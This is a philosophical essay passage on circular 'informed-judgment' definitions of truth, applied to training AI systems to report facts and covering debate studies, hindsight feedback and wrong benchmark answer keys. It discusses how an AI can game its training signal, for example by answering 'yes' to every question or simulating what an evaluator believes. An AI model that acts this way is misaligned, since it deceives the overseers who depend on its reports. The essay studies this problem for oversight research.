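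The joke passes more easily, since one can find out whether a listener is awake and understands the references without deciding whether the joke is funny. Adding "has a good sense of humour" would be risky, because it may just mean "laughs at jokes that are funny". The a priori test is also harder than it looks, because Wright's formula covers every suitable observer. If one suitable listener finds the joke funny and another doesn't, the formula implies that the joke is both funny and not funny. The informed-judgment definition has an advantage here because it refers to a particular asker, so "Would I find this funny?" can have different correct answers for different people.

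"Fully informed" is the wrong condition for jokes, though, because the best judge of a joke knows little more than she needs to understand it. A fully informed listener already knows the punch line. She could still judge that the joke is funny, since Wright's tests concern judgments rather than laughter, but she would have to work out how it strikes people who don't know the ending.

### Two kinds of circularity

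In "Two Types of Circularity" (1997), Lloyd Humberstone offers a different way to separate harmless circles from harmful ones. An account of a concept is *analytically* circular if it uses that concept to state when the concept applies. It is *inferentially* circular if people can't find out whether its conditions hold without already knowing whether the concept applies.

Some accounts are circular only in the analytic sense. Suppose a song is a hit if and only if most people believe it is a hit. The word "hit" is on both sides, but a pollster can ask people what they believe without deciding whether they are right, because the second "hit" only helps to describe their belief.

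The informed-judgment definition is similar in one respect, because it uses "the diamond is gone" to describe what the judge concludes. If the judge is a real person, the designer can ask her. But the definition requires a *fully informed* judge, and the designer can't check that she is fully informed about the diamond without checking that she isn't wrong about it, so the definition is inferentially circular too. Replacing her with an inspector who has a loupe removes the inferential circle, but a good fake could still fool the inspector.

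Burgess (2008) argues in *When is circularity in definitions benign?* that by Humberstone's test even the familiar definitions of colour are harmful, because their truth conditions are inferentially circular. For instance, to be sure that a lamp gives normal light, someone might have to check that it doesn't make white paper look red, which requires knowing that the paper is white.

Burgess concludes that the test is too demanding. People who look at a tomato in daylight are entitled to say that it is red without first proving that the light and their eyes are normal, even though they could be wrong. Their reasoning aims at warranted assertion, which means having good enough grounds to say something. Burgess thinks the definitions of colour aren't inferentially circular if they describe that kind of reasoning.

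This is a good defence of how people use colour words, but it helps much less with the vault, where the footage can give the owner good grounds for a false belief. An AI that learned to report whatever its owner has good grounds to assert would be a human simulator.

### When circular definitions have a solution

Mathematicians often use circular definitions. The online essay *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* defines x as y − 1 and y as x/2. Each definition mentions the other number, but together they determine x = −2 and y = −1. If y is defined as x + 1 instead, the two definitions give the same information, and x could be any number. The essay compares this to a landlord who explains that a big dog is any dog that isn't small, and a small dog is any dog that isn't big.

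The essay's main example is a method for sorting data into groups. The computer assigns each point to the group it fits best, recalculates each group from its points, and repeats. In a simplified version, the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the computer starts with group centres at 1 and 2. It puts the point 1 in one group and the other three in another, whose new centre is 7. The point 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it moves. The centres become 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that. The groups depend on the centres and the centres on the groups, but the circle is harmless because the positions of the points don't depend on either.

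If words like "tree" and "depressed" refer to groups of similar things, as the essay suggests, their most natural definitions may be circular in this way. A psychiatrist can use her idea of depression to group patients, use the patients to refine her idea, and repeat this until neither changes. But she needs accurate records of how the patients sleep and eat, because the process would reach a stable result just as easily with false ones.

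According to the essay, a circular definition can acceptably leave a small number of solutions, and the main concern is definitions that leave a continuous range. That is reasonable for sorting data, but in the vault with two questions, the owner wants to know which of the two remaining sets of answers is true.

### Revising a guess

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed a general theory of circular definitions in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993). In their view, such a definition gives people a rule for improving guesses about what the term applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a made-up property:

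x is G if and only if x is Socrates, or x is Plato and x is G, or x is Aristotle and x is not G

Suppose we guess that everything is G. Applying the definition to that guess makes only Socrates and Plato G. Applying it again adds Aristotle, the next application removes him, and the results keep alternating. Socrates is G whatever we guess at the start, so the definition settles his case. Plato keeps whatever status the guess gave him. Aristotle's status never settles, because he is G at one stage exactly when he wasn't at the stage before.

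The strongest argument for tolerating circular definitions is that truth behaves in the same way. "Snow is white" comes out true whatever value we start with. "This sentence is true" keeps whatever value we give it, and "this sentence is not true" switches between true and false each time we re-evaluate it. We keep using the word "true" anyway, and if truth is a legitimate concept despite these cases, a concept with a circular definition can be legitimate too. Requiring every concept to divide things sharply into those it applies to and those it doesn't would also rule out vague concepts such as "bald".

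The same method applies to the two questions about the vault if the judge of each question sees the footage and hears only the answer to the other. The consistent guesses stay as they were, like Plato's status, and the mixed ones keep switching, like Aristotle's, so the definition settles neither answer. If the judge revises one answer at a time, the mixed guesses do settle, but the result depends on which answer he revises first, and nothing in the vault determines that. Starting from yes/no (the diamond is there, but the camera is dishonest), he reaches no/no if he revises the answer about the diamond first, and yes/yes if he starts with the camera.

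Now suppose somebody finds a printed picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The judge answers no to the question about the camera, whatever he hears about the diamond. Answers that start at yes/yes change to yes/no and then to no/no, where they stay. The other starting guesses also end at no/no. The answers settle because the picture supplies a fact from outside, and they are right only if the picture means what it seems to mean.

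Some circular groups of sentences settle without any outside fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives this example:

- A: B is true or C is true.
- B: A is true.
- C: A is not true.

Whatever values we guess, after at most three revisions A and B are true and C is false. But this wouldn't help the owner, because the sentences settle the same way whether or not a thief came, so they can't carry any information about him.

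Gupta and Belnap's theory also implies that adding a circular definition, however vicious the circle, never lets anyone prove anything new in the language they had before. So nobody can learn where the carbon atoms are from a circular definition of "intended answer". Nobody can learn this from a good non-circular definition either, but someone who already knows where the atoms are can use one to work out the intended answer, which may not be possible with a circular definition.

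Alessandro Padoa described a test for this problem in 1900. Statements don't define a term if there can be two cases in which the statements all hold and everything else is the same, but the term applies differently. If "everything else" is the footage, yes/yes and no/no are two such cases.

### Whether a circle can be a training target

A defender could argue that the circle makes no difference in training. If a fully informed asker would conclude that the diamond is gone exactly when it is gone, then rewarding the answers she would give means rewarding the true ones. The AI would learn the same behaviour whether Socrates or Euthyphro was right about the order of explanation. That seems correct, and it is probably the best reason to call the circle harmless. But a trainer has to score actual answers, and can't do that just by knowing that the two targets agree.

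She could try to get the scores from the circle itself. Each night the AI answers both questions about the vault. A judge then answers each question after seeing the footage and hearing the AI's answer to the other question, and the AI earns a point if both of his answers match its own. This would penalise an AI that said the diamond was there but the camera was dishonest. But if the footage always shows a diamond, an AI that answers yes to both questions every night gets full marks, even after a theft. An honest AI gets full marks too, so training doesn't favour it, and always saying yes is easier to learn.

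Outside evidence makes this kind of score more useful. If somebody finds the picture in front of the lens, the AI that says yes/yes loses its point. A trainer who collects plenty of such evidence can also use consistency to check answers to other questions. For example, once she knows that the camera was filming a picture, she can penalise an AI that cites the footage to show that the guard never left his chair. But on nights when the thief leaves no evidence, both stories are still consistent, and she can't use consistency to choose between them.

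Jokes are much easier to train on. A designer can tell a joke to people who understand it and haven't heard it before, and reward the AI according to how funny they say it is. She has to keep the AI from choosing the audience or changing the audience's taste, but she doesn't need a separate measure of funniness to check their answers against. If Euthyphro is right about jokes, there is no hidden fact about funniness that a suitable audience could have missed.

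## What studies of better-informed judges can show

With a factual question, unlike a joke, the whole audience can miss a fact that an experimenter knows. She can ask people about a text they haven't read, give them some information about it, and count how many move towards the right answer. This tests whether information helps. Whether it can also test the informed-judgment definition depends on where she got the right answer.

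### Judges who can't read the source

Most of the evidence comes from research on AI debate, which usually compares debate with consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a setup in which a single expert argues for one answer, and the experimenters arrange for that answer to be right half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right only half the time.

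In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI systems argued to a judge using a text that only they could read. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers selected from several drafts the one preferred by another model that also lacked the text. As the arguments grew more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard a single consultant, who argued unopposed. The models already argued well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so the selection mostly strengthened the case for wrong ones, but in a debate the judge also heard the other side.

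Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weak AI judges on many tasks, including some where the debaters had no text that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly in those tasks. Part of debate's earlier success therefore probably came from debaters passing on information from the hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes finer distinctions in what judges see. Some judges see only the problem, some also see an AI's answer, some see a critic's opening response as well, and others read the full exchange.

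Two recent studies asked human judges for their answers before and after the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

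| Subject | What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but about half of the larger gain could have occurred even if the debates had only confused the judges. Random guessing would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 50%.

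The consultancy results matter more for the definition because these judges also received extra information but ended up no more accurate. In the COVID-19 study, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. So extra information doesn't reliably move people towards the right answer when someone defending one side selects the information.

The effect of new information can also depend on what a judge already believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested AI judges instructed to hold accurate general beliefs and others instructed to hold false ones. In panels of three copies of one model, reading a debate raised the first group's accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered the second group's from 10.9% to 3.9%. If more information kept pushing judges apart like this, an "informed" judge's verdict would depend on her initial beliefs. But these models were told what to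 believe, which may make them less likely to revise those beliefs than a person who is simply mistaken.

### Feedback after the consequences

Another way to inform judges is to delay their feedback until they know more about the outcome. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns to produce responses that people rate highly. If users rate a shopping assistant as soon as the conversation ends, they reward it for making them expect a good purchase. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that a real or simulated user first act on the advice. A model of the world then simulates what happens next, such as whether the item meets the user's needs, and the user gives feedback after that.

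Suppose a woman asks for a quiet fan, and the assistant recommends one that rattles. She would rate the advice highly at first and poorly after a night with the fan. The low rating depends on both the rattle and her reaction to it. Her reaction may well determine whether the purchase was good for her, just as the ice-cream taster's preference determines which flavour suits him, but it doesn't determine whether the fan rattles. That information comes from the simulator, and if it wrongly simulates a silent fan, her rating in hindsight will reward the bad advice.

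Hindsight can't help with a theft that nobody ever discovers, because the vault's owner would still give the AI a high rating.

### Separating what an evaluator values from what she believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask what one can learn from an evaluator who is wrong about what an AI did. In an early experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew that these viewers believed the hand was holding the ball could infer that they wanted it to do so, and train the robot accordingly.

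Their theory describes each possible course of AI behaviour, x, by its features. The evaluator sees an observation, o, which may be partial, and forms beliefs about those features. Two equations connect her feedback to the true value of the behaviour:

True value of x = Σ λ_f(x) × R_f

Feedback on o = Σ ε_f(o) × R_f

Both sums run over the features f. Here λ_f(x) is how strongly x really has feature f, ε_f(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes f is present, and R_f is how much she likes it. The theory assumes that the analyst knows the features, the evaluator's beliefs and her feedback, and has to work out R.

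In one of their examples, a reviewer misses a security vulnerability in some computer code. In a simpler version with made-up numbers, she gives valid code 2 points and deducts 5 for a vulnerability. She reviews two pieces of code that are both valid and vulnerable, but she notices the vulnerability only in the second.

| Code | What it contains | What she believes it contains | Her feedback | True value |
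|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid, vulnerable | valid | 2 | −3 |
| B | valid, vulnerable | valid, vulnerable | −3 | −3 |

From the judge's feedback on code A alone, the analyst learns that she likes valid code but nothing about her attitude to vulnerabilities, because her feedback would be the same if she loved them. Her feedback on code B reveals the 5-point deduction, so the analyst can compute that A is worth −3 to her, although she gave it 2 and still hasn't noticed the problem. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the feedback is enough if one can write the features of every possible behaviour as a weighted sum of the beliefs she forms about what she sees.

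The true value here is the feedback the reviewer would give if all her beliefs about the features were accurate. This defines value by informed judgment and, like Firth's and Railton's definitions, avoids circularity by taking the facts from somewhere other than that judgment. Her verdict determines how bad a vulnerability is but not whether the code has one. Lang and Forré give the correctness of a mathematical proof as an example of a feature that an evaluator may not be competent to detect.

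They also identify a version of the theory in which the circularity returns. An analyst can always describe behaviour with a single feature, "goodness", and say that the evaluator likes goodness. The equations then hold trivially, but knowing how much goodness each behaviour has would mean already knowing its value, which is what she wanted to infer. The theory is useful only if the features are easier to know than the value.

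Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features is enough if it can represent everything the true set can, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model. Someone would then have to check that those representations cover what the evaluator means, which is close to the problem of finding a direct translator.

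### Why such studies can't test the definition itself

The researchers had fixed the correct answers before the judges read anything, which let them find that consultancy didn't help. If they had instead treated each judge's conclusion after reading as correct, every method would have scored 100%.

People wrote the answer keys too, so a defender of the informed-judgment definition can fairly say that the experiments compare poorly informed people with better-informed ones, and that debate moves the first group's answers closer to the second's. But the truth-first view predicts the same result, since better-informed people are more likely to be right.

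To separate the two views, an experimenter would need a fully informed judge who gave the wrong answer, but the definition implies that no such judge exists. If one seemed to turn up, a defender of the definition could say that the judge must have lacked some fact or reasoned incorrectly. The defender could make the definition testable by fixing in advance what counts as fully informed, such as having read the whole text twice. But then the definition would almost certainly fail, because people sometimes misread a text even after reading it twice.

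The definition depends on well-informed judges agreeing, and an experimenter can test whether they do without an answer key. If they don't, the definition may give no single answer. But agreement is weak evidence that the judges are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three identical AI models discussed a debate they had all read. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the researchers required panels to reach consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% among panels in which most judges had accurate general beliefs.

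Discussion barely changed the human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% after they read a debate and 62.2% after they talked it over with others. Combining their separate judgments by majority vote gave 62.5%.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these percentages depend on the key. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, and the key is wrong with probability e, independently of her mistakes. Then:

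measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the answer key is wrong, a judge who is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect judge scores 90%.

Errors on this scale do occur. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. Even so, the first public example contained a meaningless formula. In a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the example's author thanked the outside reader who had noticed it.

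Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. The revision on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These problems didn't necessarily all have wrong answers. Epoch's error estimate at the original release, which Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives as 7%, also included hopelessly ambiguous questions and faults in the answer-checking program.

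Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in physics when they asked experts to audit six sets of questions for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* In the three sets drawn from public sources, the experts examined 152 cases where an AI had apparently failed and attributed only four to errors by the AI. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent (√6/18)P. In another set, HLE-Physics, the measured accuracy of GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, partly because the auditors had removed 86 of the 202 questions.

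For four of the six sets, however, the auditors looked only at questions where the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol wrong, so they missed any mistakes the model shared with the key. *From Small to Large* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical questions, reduced this risk by including 60 questions that all twelve tested models had "solved". Claude chose its own answer before rating the key and didn't see the other models' answers. It could still share their mistakes, and clinicians have yet to confirm its 125 flags.

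### Two readings of a corrected key

The FrontierMath revision seems to support the truth-first view. Experts wrote the original answers and other experts checked them, so if expert judgment made an answer correct, there would have been little to correct. No one thinks the revision changed the mathematics. An AI that gave the corrected answer in 2025 was right, even if it lost a point for it. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions for CritPt, a set of physics problems, so their auditors derived the answers from the problems alone.

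The defender can reply that her definition refers to fully informed experts, and the experts who wrote the answer keys weren't fully informed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives examples that support her. Several contributors found mistakes in their questions when they had to write out their solutions, and many revised questions, and sometimes answers, after reading AI models' replies. They made these corrections by reconsidering their earlier judgments, not by comparing the key directly with the truth. Her position is also more plausible in mathematics than in the vault example, because some philosophers hold that a mathematical statement is true only if someone could in principle prove it. There is no similar reason to think that a theft occurred only if there is evidence of it.

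Correcting answer keys is compatible with both readings, but the defender still has to explain why the reviewers count as better informed than the authors. Judging later isn't enough, because a persuasive AI could talk an author out of a correct answer, just as a majority talked some of the AI judges out of theirs. The defender could say that a reviewer is better informed because the reviewer noticed that the author had divided by a quantity that might be zero. That explains the correction well, but it relies on a fact about the derivation that was true before anyone noticed it. The defender could instead list conditions for being better informed, such as having written out the solution and consulted a colleague. But expert authorship and peer review also sound like good conditions, and FrontierMath had both and still needed corrections.

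Many corrections address problems in the question rather than a wrong answer. Among the medical questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 of the auditor's flags held up on a second review. The auditor considered the key wrong or outdated in only 6 of these cases, the question ambiguous or flawed in 39, and another answer equally defensible in 15. The physicists likewise repaired 29 of the 50 questions in a set on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. They typically added a missing assumption or clarified a convention. To do this, they had to work out which question the writer meant to ask, and the writer's own judgment does carry special authority on that point.

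Computers can now do some of the checking. For the problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, an AI has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify each step, so whether the proof works doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. But someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch warns that errors may remain.
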